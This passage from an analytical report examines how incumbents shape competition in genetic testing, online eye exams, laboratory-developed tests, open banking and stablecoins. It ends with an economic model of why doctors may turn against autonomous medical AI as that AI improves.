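Two companies announced BRCA tests by noon that day. Myriad sued competitors the next month over patent claims that it said the Court had not addressed, but by February 2015 all those cases had ended in dismissal or in a promise by Myriad not to sue. In 2015, the start-up Color Genomics began selling a $249 panel of 19 genes, including both BRCA genes. Cook-Deegan and colleagues report that in May 2022, 24 companies offered tests for the two BRCA genes alone, and 43 offered panels covering many genes linked to breast and gynaecological cancers.

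The ruling clearly let competitors in, but it is harder to say how much it cut prices. Cheaper sequencing would have put pressure on Myriad anyway, and the way insurers paid for tests changed in January 2013. Until then Medicare had paid for each segment of DNA that a laboratory read, and Myriad billed for more than 80 segments. Medicare then switched to paying by gene or disease, which gave laboratories less control over the price. But without the ruling, competitors would probably have kept leaving the BRCA genes off their panels, as they had before June 2013.

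Court decisions on patents have also hurt inventors of new tests. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a patent on the link between the level of a substance in a patient's blood and how well a drug works. Lower courts later struck down patents on a major advance in detecting fetal abnormalities from DNA and on a heart-risk test based on a natural protein. The company with the blood test for pancreatic cancer would probably struggle to patent its pattern of proteins too.

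Many patent lawyers want Congress to reverse these decisions because they fear that investors will avoid diagnostics. Venture capital for molecular diagnostics did fall relative to other fields. But the number of genetic tests on the American market grew from about 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000, and Cook-Deegan and colleagues found no shortage of innovation overall. The number of tests is a poor measure of their quality, so the concern about investment may still be valid. A company that cannot patent its test also has more reason to keep its data secret.

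### The records that outlasted the patents

Sequencing shows how a patient's gene differs from the usual version, but not whether the difference matters. Scientists have found tens of thousands of BRCA variants, and *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories* notes that the great majority are harmless. When the evidence is too thin or contradictory to classify a variant, the laboratory reports a "variant of uncertain significance". *Variants of uncertain significance in BRCA* explains that this result gives the patient no clear indication of whether her risk is raised.

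Records of earlier patients can show whether a rare genetic variant is harmful. Suppose a woman with breast cancer carries such a variant, and her sister has had breast cancer too. The sister has about a 50% chance of carrying the variant if it is harmless, and almost certainly carries it if it causes the cancer in this family, so one family is weak evidence. But if a laboratory has seen ten such families and all ten sisters carry the variant, the chance of that result with a harmless variant is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in 1,000. A new laboratory with equally good machines may have seen only one of those families.

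Myriad stopped sharing its variant data with public databases in late 2004. *Our Shared Code* reports the company's claim that only 3% of its tests gave an uncertain result, compared with about 20% at most European laboratories. Myriad used this claim to sell its tests, and laboratories may differ in their patients and in how much evidence they require, but Myriad's advantage could well have been large. Interpretation is also expensive. Some professionals quoted in *Big Data Sharing* estimated that it costs ten times as much as sequencing a whole genome.

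A patent expires, and its owner must publish the invention to get it, but Myriad could keep its records secret indefinitely. It had built up much of the collection while its patents kept other American laboratories from building their own. However, the company had paid to collect and analyse the data, and it had some grounds for distrusting the public alternatives. In 2015 its scientists reported that public databases often disagreed about the same BRCA variant. Such disagreements are a good reason to use those databases carefully and to add better data to them.

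The US National Institutes of Health opened a free public database called ClinVar in 2013. Laboratories submit their classifications of genetic variants, with supporting evidence. A laboratory can use what others have learned about a variant it has never seen, and can find out when another laboratory disagrees with its classification. Myriad's competitors had good reason to contribute because each had few records of its own. Clinics also submitted results from Myriad's reports after removing patients' names, which made part of the company's private collection public without its help. By 2023 Myriad was submitting classifications itself. ClinVar reduced the advantage of private records but did not eliminate it, because a classification usually comes without the full family histories behind it.

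### Did gene patents reduce research?

Myriad's critics said that its patents stifled research as well as competition. This is difficult to test by comparing patented genes with others, because companies try to patent the most promising ones. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) confirmed that patented genes looked more valuable even before they were patented.

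Sampat and Williams dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Second, they used differences between patent examiners, a method that Ouellette (2015) highly recommended in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and which one handles an application is largely a matter of luck. If patents block research, genes in applications that went to lenient examiners should attract less of it afterwards. They found no important average effect of gene patents on later scientific research or commercial investment with either method.

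This was a surprise because earlier studies, which mostly counted citations, had suggested that patents might deter follow-on work by 30% or more, according to Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014). Williams, one of the same economists, had also studied restrictions imposed by contract rather than by patent, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Celera, which raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA, restricted the use of its gene data by contract for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same genes. Those genes led to about 20% to 30% less later research and product development.

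One possible explanation is that a patent makes the gene's sequence public, whereas researchers had to accept Celera's terms to use its data. If so, Myriad's private records may have harmed research more than its patents did, though two studies of different restrictions cannot establish that. Sampat and Williams averaged over many genes, and few owners enforced their patents as aggressively as Myriad, so the study's result is compatible with the high price and lack of choice that Myriad's patients faced.

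### Online eye tests

Optometrists examine eyes, prescribe glasses and often sell them too. Opternative, a Chicago company founded in 2012 by an optometrist and a business partner, let people test their eyesight online at home. Users stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions about what appeared on it. For $35, an eye doctor licensed in the user's state reviewed the answers and decided whether to write a prescription. The test was open to people aged 18 to 55 who already had a prescription, and the company told them it did not replace a full eye examination.

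The company began offering the test in South Carolina in 2014. Two years later, after lobbying by the state's optometrists, legislators passed a bill against prescribing lenses solely on the basis of such a measurement, or through any automated application that produced one. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, saying it would "stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". The legislature overrode the veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate, according to FindLaw's *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*. Doctors could still use the test alongside an office visit, although its purpose was to let patients avoid that visit.

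Other states had similar rules. Around 2018, mHealthIntelligence listed eleven states and the District of Columbia as prohibiting remote eye examinations. An Indiana bill to expand telemedicine originally covered glasses and contact lenses (Satterlund 2018, *US states and the ocular care battle*), and the state's optometrists opposed it. The final law excluded lenses, along with opioids and abortion drugs, according to the Institute for Justice, which represents the company.

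The optometrists had a serious medical argument. An eye examination can reveal glaucoma, diabetes or high blood pressure before the patient notices anything, and a badly fitting contact lens can scar the eye without causing symptoms. The South Carolina Court of Common Pleas' *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant-Intervenor* (2024) upheld the law for these reasons and because people may mistake a prescription check for a full examination.

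Ophthalmologists, medical doctors who specialise in eyes, know at least as much about these diseases, and many were less worried. Their national academy was neutral on remote tests. Kurt Heitman, an ophthalmologist in South Carolina, said that young, healthy people with glasses do not need an office visit every year (Holdman 2026, *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams for glasses*). The company's lawyer said that optometrists wanted those visits so they could sell glasses. The split between the professions suggests that income mattered, but the evidence is mixed, since the state's general medical association also supported the law (AOA, *Patient Victory in South Carolina Decision To Dismiss Baseless Opternative Lawsuit*).

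The law does worse on whether any evidence could satisfy the objection, because even a perfectly accurate online test would remain illegal. In 2017 Connecticut chose a narrower rule, which both sides welcomed. It allowed online tests once a patient had had an initial examination in person and a first renewal. FTC staff (2018) similarly advised legislators in Washington State to avoid restrictions that went beyond well-founded safety concerns.

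Opternative sued South Carolina over its ban in October 2016. The courts spent almost six years deciding whether the company had the right to sue, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 21 January 2026. To win, Opternative had to disprove every conceivable justification for the law. The court acknowledged that the optometrists' expert evidence also contained support for the opposite conclusion, but found enough support for the public health justification to uphold the law. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the ban is good policy.

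The FDA had a separate objection that was easier to justify. RAPS reported that the American Optometric Association had complained to the agency that nobody had reviewed the test's safety or accuracy. In June 2016 the FDA told Opternative that it needed to submit the test for review. The company kept selling it, and the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) ordered it to stop. The company, by then renamed Visibly, did not begin a recall until May 2019, according to Mintz's *Telemedicine Platform Recalled Over Failure to Obtain Pre-Market Clearance or Approval* (2019). The optometrists stood to gain from this complaint as well, but they were right that the company had skipped safety review.

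The FDA cleared a Visibly product in August 2022, though for a narrower purpose than the original test. The clearance, reproduced in Innolitics' *Visibly Digital Acuity Product* (2022), covers only a check of whether people aged 22 to 40 have normal vision, with or without their current lenses. In a study of 329 people, the software's results matched those from a standard eye chart for about 76%. An eye doctor can use the result to renew a prescription if the patient's vision has not changed. Visibly now operates in 35 states, but the ban in South Carolina remains.

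### Laboratories against the FDA

Theranos used an exemption for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For decades the FDA chose not to enforce its device rules on these tests, though it reviews the test kits that companies sell to laboratories.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out the exemption over four years. Much of the burden would have fallen on newcomers, because the agency planned to let most tests already on the market skip its review. The trade association for established laboratories sued to block the rule, although Stigler's theory suggests that those laboratories might have welcomed it. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, filed a second suit and called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test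 (LDT) Final Rule*.

The laboratories also develop new tests and change old ones, so FDA review could have raised their costs. They argued that their tests were professional services and that Congress had given the FDA power only over devices. They also feared that reviews would delay tests for rare diseases and new infections, which may have too few customers to cover the cost of an application. The FDA's best reply was that a wrong result does the same harm to a patient whether it comes from a kit or an in-house test. Kit makers also had a commercial reason to want the same rules for laboratories.

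On 31 March 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, ruled for the laboratories and struck down the whole rule. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) explains that Jordan relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The government did not appeal (Levenson, 2025), and the FDA withdrew the rule that September. Congress could still give the FDA the power to regulate laboratory-developed tests, but the VALID Act, which would have done so, failed in 2022.

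The laboratories' lawsuit was a case of incumbents resisting oversight rather than blocking a rival, because their victory made entry easier for careful and careless newcomers alike. The danger is that patients will act on inaccurate results. The ruling also does not fit the definition of capture well, because the judge based it on what Congress had authorised. A judge can be right about that even if patients would be safer with the rule.

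### AI tests built on private records

The pancreatic cancer company needs blood taken from people who seemed healthy and later developed the disease. About 13 in every 100,000 Americans receive this diagnosis each year. To find 500 samples taken within two years before a diagnosis, the company would need blood samples from about 1.9 million people, if they were typical of the population. A hospital network or laboratory that already has such a collection could keep competitors out even without a patent.

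ClinVar's approach would only partly help AI developers. Laboratories can share a gene variant's classification in a few words, without revealing who the patient was. An AI developer usually needs the original scans or blood measurements, linked to what later happened to each patient, and these are much harder to share safely. A newcomer could instead train its AI system on an established system's answers, as clinics recovered Myriad's classifications from its reports, but the established system's owner can forbid this in its contracts. Governments could also require access, as some have done with bank data.

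South Carolina's eye law bans a method instead of setting a standard, so it could block even a better test. Software can already detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A future home test that combined such photographs with a vision check would address part of the court's concern about missed disease. The ban on prescriptions from automated applications would probably still apply, and the developer would have to persuade the legislature to change it.

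The Texas ruling gives an AI developer a reason to open its own laboratory. A developer that sells its software or a kit to other laboratories generally needs the FDA's permission, but it may avoid that review by running the test in-house. Patients and doctors would then depend heavily on the developer's account of the test's accuracy, especially if nobody else had enough samples to check it. An independent body could keep a set of samples with known outcomes, send them to the laboratory without the outcomes and publish the error rate. This check would not require the developer to give its training data to a competitor.

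## Fintech: control of bank data and payment systems

Only a customer's bank has the full record of the customer's account, and the bank may compete with the financial app that needs it. The app cannot collect this data on its own, whereas a diagnostics company that cannot get a hospital's records can collect its own blood samples, though at great expense.

### What an app needs from banks

Financial technology companies, or fintechs, usually depend on banks for customer data, payment rails and a charter. Payment rails are the networks that move money between accounts. The cheapest in the United States is the Automated Clearing House (ACH), which a company can use only through a bank. A charter is the licence to operate as a bank, which is required to hold insured deposits. Most fintechs use a partner bank's charter.

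Partner banks are often small because of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. When a customer pays by card, the shop pays a fee called interchange, most of which goes to the bank that issued the card. The Act capped this fee for debit cards but exempted small banks. McKenzie explains in *Open Banking and payments competition* that the exemption gave fintechs and their partner banks income to share. These partnerships can fail badly, as they did for customers of apps that relied on Synapse. In September 2026, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of working with other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Bank Partner Rules to Drive Innovation* (2026).

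Consider an app that uses an AI model to predict when a customer will run short of money, then moves savings to cover the rent. It would probably get its information through a *data aggregator*, a company that fetches customers' bank data, with their permission, for other financial apps. Plaid, the largest in the United States, links about 8,000 apps to 12,000 financial institutions. A request typically works like this:

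1. *Consent.* The app tells the customer which data it wants, what for and for how long, and the customer agrees.
2. *Login.* The aggregator sends the customer to the bank's own website or app to log in and choose which accounts to share.
3. *Token.* The bank gives the aggregator a token, a code that lets it read those accounts without knowing the password. The customer can cancel it.
4. *Request.* The aggregator sends the token through an application programming interface (API), a channel for other companies' software. The bank checks the token and returns the balance, the transactions or the account number.
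5. *Delivery.* The aggregator puts the data into a standard format and passes it to the app.

The aggregator can then repeat the last two steps several times a day without any action by the customer. An older method, screen scraping, does not use a token. Instead, the customer hands over the bank password, and software logs in and copies what is on the screen. FinRegLab (2025), a research centre that tests new financial technology, cites an official estimate that half of all attempted transfers in 2022 still used this method.

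The app's bank moves money by using the account number to pull a payment over ACH. The payment does not travel through the API, but the API makes it practical by letting the app check at the checkout whether the account exists and holds enough money. A shop that knows only the account number cannot check either.

The gap between card fees and bank-transfer fees explains why banks care so much about account data. By McKenzie's figures, interchange on a $50 purchase is about 23.5 cents with a capped debit card and perhaps $1.50 with a credit card. The ACH network's own fee is about a fiftieth of a cent. McKenzie advises Stripe, a payments company that profits from these cheaper transfers, but card companies have also treated them as a threat. When Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion in 2020, its board heard that Plaid could cost Visa's debit business $300 million to $500 million a year.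 Visa's chief executive called the purchase an insurance policy. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal, and the companies abandoned it in January 2021.

### The fight over section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give customers their account information in electronic form on request. It leaves the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The section does not specify who may ask on a customer's behalf or who should bear the cost, as the CFPB noted in its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025).

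The CFPB did not finish its rule on sharing bank data until October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) describes its main terms. Banks with at least $850 million in assets had to share 24 months of transactions with any company the customer authorised, and the largest banks had until April 2026 to comply. The company could use the data only as reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested, and the bank could not charge anyone for access. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the CFPB the day the rule was finished, together with a Kentucky bank and that state's bankers' association.

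In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB sided with the banks and asked the court to strike down its own rule. In July JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, sent aggregators price lists for access that had been free. The charges came to hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher rates for payments companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Plaid's bill alone could have reached $300 million a year, or 75% of its 2024 revenue.

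The CFPB changed course again. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025) attributes the reversal to complaints from cryptocurrency backers, including Donald Trump Jr. and the White House adviser David Sacks. Crypto exchanges rely on cheap bank transfers to bring in customers' money. On 29 July the court paused the lawsuit so the agency could write a new rule. Olson's theory of dispersed losers does not fit this episode, because the people facing the fees included wealthy investors with access to the White House.

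At first, almost all aggregators refused to negotiate with JPMorgan, but in September Plaid agreed to pay. "The biggest player has already caved," a former CFPB official told Bloomberg Government in *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025). By mid-November, JPMorgan had new contracts with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which together made more than 95% of the requests for its customers' data, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025). The aggregators reportedly negotiated lower prices, but the companies kept the terms secret.

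On 29 October, Judge Danny Reeves delayed the 2024 rule's deadlines and found that the banks would probably win their case. That finding counts against McKenzie's view that their legal arguments were a pretext. The CFPB planned to let banks recover only their costs, and hoped to finish the new rule by the end of 2025 but missed that date. In early August 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that the CFPB had sent a proposal to the White House for a review that normally takes up to 90 days. The proposal was not yet public. Later that month, Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the proposal treated fees.

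### The case for charging and the case against

JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests from aggregators in June 2025, and customers had started only 13% of them, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The bank says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its secure channels, while aggregators charge apps for data they collect for free. An executive at PNC, another large bank, argued that companies with free and unlimited access have little reason to limit what they take. A JPMorgan managing director said at a panel covered by Payments Dive that companies became "more judicious" about their requests once the bank announced it would charge.

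Plaid replied that every request begins with a customer's permission, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Chase Says Most API Calls Come From FinTechs*. An app that warns of an overdraft has to check the balance even when the customer doesn't have it open. Banks' own systems also account for some of the traffic. FinRegLab notes that some banks require a separate request for each app a customer uses, while others let an aggregator pass the same data to several apps. The 13% figure is therefore weak evidence of waste, though it shows that the number of requests depends heavily on choices customers never see.

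Fraud is a more serious concern. If someone uses a stolen account number to take money, federal law generally requires the customer's bank to refund it, and the bank may be unable to recover the loss from the app that leaked the number. The 2024 rule did not change who pays. McKenzie accepts that banks bear this risk but notes that they have long borne similar losses on cheques without charging for each cheque. Plaid says it is misleading to claim that aggregators bring more fraud. Neither side has published loss figures detailed enough to settle the dispute.

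The fintechs' main argument is that banks are engaging in foreclosure, which means shutting out competitors by controlling something they need. Stripe (2025) told the CFPB that access fees would make payments from bank accounts less viable and protect banks' income from cards. The higher prices for payments companies support this argument. Stripe also alleges that banks' contracts allow them to slow down or degrade access. Some banks replace account numbers with substitutes that a thief could not use elsewhere. Stripe found that payments using these substitutes failed because of invalid bank data three times as often as payments using the same banks' ordinary account numbers. The substitutes have a security purpose, so a regulator would need to measure their reliability before treating them as obstruction.

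The banks' lawsuit also made an argument that could be a bigger obstacle than any fee. Section 1033 covers requests from a customer's "agent, trustee, or representative", and the banks argued that a representative must be a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Most apps do not accept that duty. Stripe says that large banks did not raise this argument while the CFPB was writing the rule and, to its knowledge, had never required a fiduciary duty in their contracts with aggregators. This suggests that the banks did not consider the duty essential to safety.

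### Telling a cost-based fee from an exclusionary one

A cost-based fee equals the yearly cost of the interface divided by the number of requests. Suppose a bank spends $300 million to build the interface, spreads that over ten years, and pays another $25 million a year to run it. At June 2025's volume, JPMorgan would receive about 22.7 billion requests a year, so a bank with that much traffic would need to charge 0.24 cents per request.

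JPMorgan Chase says that aggregators now pay an average of a quarter of a cent per request. If its costs are similar to those in the example, that price could simply recover them. The price it first asked is harder to explain as cost recovery. Plaid made 57% of the requests in June 2025, equivalent to 12.9 billion a year. A bill of $300 million would therefore have been 2.3 cents per request, about nine times the later average. At a quarter of a cent, Plaid would pay about $32 million a year. This comparison is rough because it sets the highest reported bill for one company against an average for all of them, but it suggests that the aggregators won large concessions.

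A bank's average price per request can also be low even if it charges a high price for the one use that threatens it. Stripe cites a report that one bank planned to charge 5 cents for a balance check and up to 20 cents for a payment-related request. A shop's payment app that needed both could pay 25 cents on a $50 sale, slightly more than the 23.5 cents of debit card interchange it was trying to avoid. At a quarter of a cent per request, the app would pay half a cent for both.

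Sending an account number costs the bank the same whether the app uses it for budgeting or for payments, so a higher price for payments needs another justification, such as measured fraud losses. The extra charge is probably cost-based if it follows those losses and falls when an app improves its security, and probably exclusionary if it follows the card income the bank stands to lose. In the $50 sale, a bank that wanted to earn the same however the customer paid would charge its cost plus the 23.5 cents of lost card income. The economists William Baumol and Robert Willig defended a similar pricing rule for telephone networks because it lets in any competitor that can do the rest of the job more cheaply. But the rule also preserves any excess profit the incumbent was earning, so customers may gain little.

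Regulators need the banks' cost data to apply such a test. FinRegLab thinks there are reasonable arguments for letting banks recover operating costs, partly because fees would discourage needless requests. But the CFPB found in its first attempt that nobody had given it enough detail to set a standard fee. The simplest remedy would be to let banks charge only if they provide an audited statement of costs. Banks have no reason to produce this evidence when secrecy helps them bargain, and the condition would give them one.

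The number of apps connected to JPMorgan has risen by 80%, to more than 20,000, since it began making these agreements, so modest fees have not stopped fintechs from connecting. But the total does not show how many are payment apps, and Plaid had said it did not plan to pass the cost on to its customers. A smaller aggregator might be unable to absorb the same fee, in which case the deal would protect Plaid as well as the bank.

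AI makes the terms of access to bank data more important because software that manages money needs fresh data. An AI agent that checks a balance four times a day makes 1,460 requests a year, which would cost $3.65 at a quarter of a cent per request and $73 at 5 cents. FinRegLab warns that if API access becomes too expensive or uncertain, developers may instead build AI systems that log in with customers' passwords. Banks would then lose both the fees and the security that the API was supposed to provide.

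### Britain's nine banks

Britain was the first to settle the question of access to bank data. In 2016 its Competition and Markets Authority found that only 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year and that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for them. It ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to open their data and to pay for an independent body to write a common technical standard. The system opened in January 2018. A European law that took effect at the same time gave licensed companies the right to read accounts and start payments without signing a contract with the bank or paying it a fee.

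Britain also dealt with safety and liability separately from access. An app needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority and must carry insurance. The bank immediately refunds the customer for an unauthorised payment and can then recover the money from the payment app if the app was at fault. The American banks' complaint about unpaid fraud losses would be much weaker under such a rule.

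Open banking had about a million British users in January 2020 and 13.3 million by March 2025. They made 31 million payments that month, less than 1% of all payments in the country. Early on, customers had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many did not. The rule was meant to prevent fraud, but regulators later replaced it with a simpler confirmation inside the app.

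The order required banks to support free recurring transfers between a customer's own accounts, but not to offer the same service for paying shops or utilities. Banks and fintechs then spent years negotiating prices and liability for those payments, which could compete directly with cards.

British uptake is not obviously better than American uptake, despite the order. The CFPB estimated that 100 million Americans, nearly 40% of adults, had authorised data transfers by 2022, before any rule existed. This is not directly comparable with the British figure, which counts active users rather than everyone who has ever connected an account, but voluntary access evidently reached many people while American banks allowed it. The advantage of the British system is that a bank cannot withdraw access or set a new price once an app becomes a threat. British banks also had less interchange revenue to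 lose, because the law capped the fee at 0.2% of a purchase for debit cards and 0.3% for credit cards.

### Charters and master accounts

A fintech can avoid depending on a partner bank by becoming a bank itself, but this is slow and expensive. Varo, an app-based American company, spent about three years and, by its own account, nearly $100 million to obtain a full national bank charter in 2020.

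In 2018 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, offered a narrower national charter for fintechs that did not take deposits. State regulators fought it in court. The charter would have let a lender operate nationwide under one regulator and avoid many states' limits on interest rates, so the states were defending both their own authority and a protection for borrowers. New York won in 2019, but an appeals court threw out its case in 2021 because the state could not point to a fintech that had applied for the charter and would escape its rules. The appeals court did not decide whether the charter was lawful, and the long uncertainty discouraged companies from applying.

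More recently, companies have sought national trust charters, which allow them to hold assets for customers but not to take ordinary insured deposits. In December 2025 the Comptroller conditionally approved five for digital-asset companies, including Circle and Ripple. Banking associations objected that such companies would gain the standing of a national bank without meeting all the same requirements. The objection is fair if the missing rules address risks the companies take, but making them pay insurance premiums for deposits they do not hold would be harder to justify.

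Even a chartered bank needs a *master account*, an account at one of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, to use the central bank's payment systems directly. Custodia, a Wyoming bank for digital-asset businesses, applied for one in October 2020 and was refused in January 2023. It had promised to hold enough cash and safe assets to cover all its deposits, which would remove one common cause of bank failure, but the Federal Reserve was worried about other risks, including money laundering and Custodia's concentration in crypto. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2025 that the Reserve Banks may refuse a master account to a legally eligible bank.

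The refusal does not look like protection for incumbents on this evidence alone, since the concerns were specific and crypto companies had recently collapsed. But offering only full access or none is a blunt way to address those concerns. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a limited "payment account" that would pay no interest, allow no overdrafts or emergency loans, and cap the balance. The Bank of England had already opened settlement accounts to non-bank payment companies in 2017, and the money-transfer company TransferWise, now Wise, began using one in 2018.

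### Interest on stablecoins

A *stablecoin* is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer keeps the buyers' money in reserves such as short-term government debt. If that debt pays 4%, reserves of $1,000 earn $40 a year. The dispute is over whether token holders may receive any of that $40. Many American checking accounts pay no interest, so banks would face unwelcome competition if token holders received a share.

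The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, forbids stablecoin issuers from paying interest to holders. It did not clearly forbid crypto exchanges from paying rewards on stablecoins issued by other companies. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, was paying about 4% on some balances. Banking groups called this a loophole and asked Congress to close it, and their campaign continued into 2026. In January, the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote on a wider crypto bill after Coinbase withdrew its support, partly because of proposed limits on rewards.

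Banks argue that they fund loans with deposits, so credit would become scarcer if customers moved their money into stablecoins, especially credit from small local banks. They cited a government estimate that $6.6 trillion in deposits was at risk. That was roughly the total of all checking-type deposits, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Stablecoins totalled less than $300 billion at the time.

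Deposits that leave one bank tend to reappear at another. If a customer moves $1,000 from a small bank into a stablecoin, the issuer may use it to buy government debt from a pension fund, which puts the $1,000 in its bank account. Total deposits have not changed, but the small bank has lost $1,000 it could have lent in its town, and the pension fund probably uses a large bank. The banks' argument that stablecoins reduce local lending is therefore stronger than their argument that stablecoins reduce total lending.

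Stablecoins can also suffer runs. In March 2023 the price of USDC, Circle's token, fell below 90 cents after the company disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. A ban on interest might limit the damage from such a run by keeping the stablecoin market small, but it would not make the reserves safer. Rules on what an issuer may hold and how quickly it must redeem tokens address the danger more directly, without stopping customers from earning a return.

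American banks have faced this kind of competition before. From the 1930s, federal rules limited the interest they could pay on deposits. When market rates rose in the 1970s, savers moved their deposits to money market funds, which invested in short-term debt and passed on the return. The funds held more than $200 billion by 1982. Congress responded that year by letting banks offer accounts that paid competitive rates, so savers kept the better return and banks could win back deposits. The concern about stability also proved justified, since the government had to support money market funds during the panics of 2008 and 2020.

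## Autonomous AI in medical care: why support can turn into opposition

Banks opposed interest on stablecoins from the start because they never stood to gain from it. Doctors' incentives around AI can change, because software that at first saves them work may later do the work that earns their fees. *Assistive AI* helps a professional who still makes the decision and bills for it, while *autonomous AI* makes the decision alone. Under *required human review*, which a law or an insurer may impose, a paid professional must check the AI's output in each case. This check is separate from the FDA's safety review of the product.

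Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, use an economic model to show how a profession could welcome AI and then turn against it as it improves. The paper is theoretical and contains no new data. They use real cases to illustrate the incentives, without claiming to know anyone's motives.

### How a practice's gain from AI rises and falls

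Suppose an insurer pays a radiology practice $40 to read a chest X-ray, and the radiologist's time is worth $20, leaving a margin of $20. A program that prepares the image and takes measurements saves $10 of the radiologist's time, so the practice gains $10 per reading. If the program can write the whole report alone, the practice loses the $20 margin. It still keeps the $10 if it runs the AI service and gets paid for it, but it is $10 worse off than before AI.

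Fooken and colleagues write the provider's gain per case as

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q),

where q is the AI's capability, B is the savings the practice keeps, θ is its margin on each paid review, and x is the number of paid reviews it loses per case. Some X-rays are harder to read than others, so the gain turns into a loss gradually. In the main example, difficulty follows a standard bell curve. AI can assist with any report whose difficulty is below q, but it can replace the radiologist only if the difficulty is below q − δ. The lag δ exists because a radiologist can catch an assistant's errors, whereas AI working alone must be accurate enough without that check. If Φ(q) is the share of the bell curve below q, then

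s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ),

where b is the saving on a report that AI can assist with and e is the number of reviews per case that it could eventually replace. The example sets b = 1/4, e = 1, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2. As fractions of a $40 fee, these values match the X-ray practice above.

| AI capability (q) | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can do alone | Practice's gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|
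| −1 | 16% | 2% | $1.13 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $1.91 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | about zero |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | −$7.05 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | −$10.00 |

The practice's gain peaks near q = −0.19, turns negative near 0.69 and approaches a loss of 25% of the fee. Each reading that AI takes over comes with more than $20 of new savings elsewhere before the peak and less than $20 afterward. The practice would never turn against AI if the full saving b exceeded θe, the margin it could eventually lose. With a saving of $25 a report instead of $10, it would still be $5 ahead when AI did everything.

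Doctors' support therefore depends on what the AI does as well as how well it does it. A measuring tool saves doctors time, and they are still paid for the report, whereas a program that clears normal scans removes some of those paid reports. Doctors will probably turn against the scan-clearing program at a lower level of capability than the measuring tool, especially in screening, where most scans are normal.

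### What an insurer under doctors' influence would do

Doctors can influence which AI services an insurer covers, but they do not decide alone. To represent this, Fooken and colleagues borrow from *Protection for Sale* (1994), in which the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled industries that offer politicians contributions in return for tariffs. Here the policymaker is a public or private insurer, and "contributions" include any form of influence, such as a seat on an advisory committee or a public campaign. The policymaker maximises

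provider gain + λ × patient value,

where patient value means the worth of the health gains minus what patients pay through taxes and premiums. With λ at 3/4, as in the example, the policymaker will give up $1 of patient value for 75 cents of gain to doctors.

Suppose an independent body sets the rules on human review, and the insurer decides only how many cases to switch to AI. Patients would want it to keep switching cases until the next one brought them no net benefit. The influenced insurer instead stops when the next case is worth −s/λ to patients. At a capability of 2, practices lose $7.05 per case, so the insurer stops when the next case would still be worth $9.40 to patients. With near-perfect AI, that figure is $13.33. While doctors still gain from AI, the insurer switches too many cases. When their gain peaks, it switches cases that leave patients up to $2.54 worse off per case.

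Better AI can lead to less AI use. In the example, as the share of reports that AI can do alone rises from 22% to 96%, the share of cases the insurer covers falls from 48% to 39%. Over the same range, the share that would be best for patients rises from 46% to 54%.

An insurer that also sets the review rules can keep doctors happier by covering the AI and paying for a radiologist's report as well. In the example, one AI case in six gets a paid report that patients would not choose to buy. These reports bring practices $3.33 per AI case and cost patients $2.22 after subtracting the medical value of the extra check. A direct payment of $3.33 would cost patients the full amount, and voters might notice it more. With the extra reviews, AI use doesn't fall below the level that is best for patients until AI can do about 51% of reports alone, rather than 38%. Even so, patients in the example are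 better off at every level of AI capability if an independent body sets the review rules.

These reviews are excessive only if doctors' income is counted purely as a cost. If a dollar to a doctor counted as much as a dollar to a patient, three quarters of the excess would disappear.

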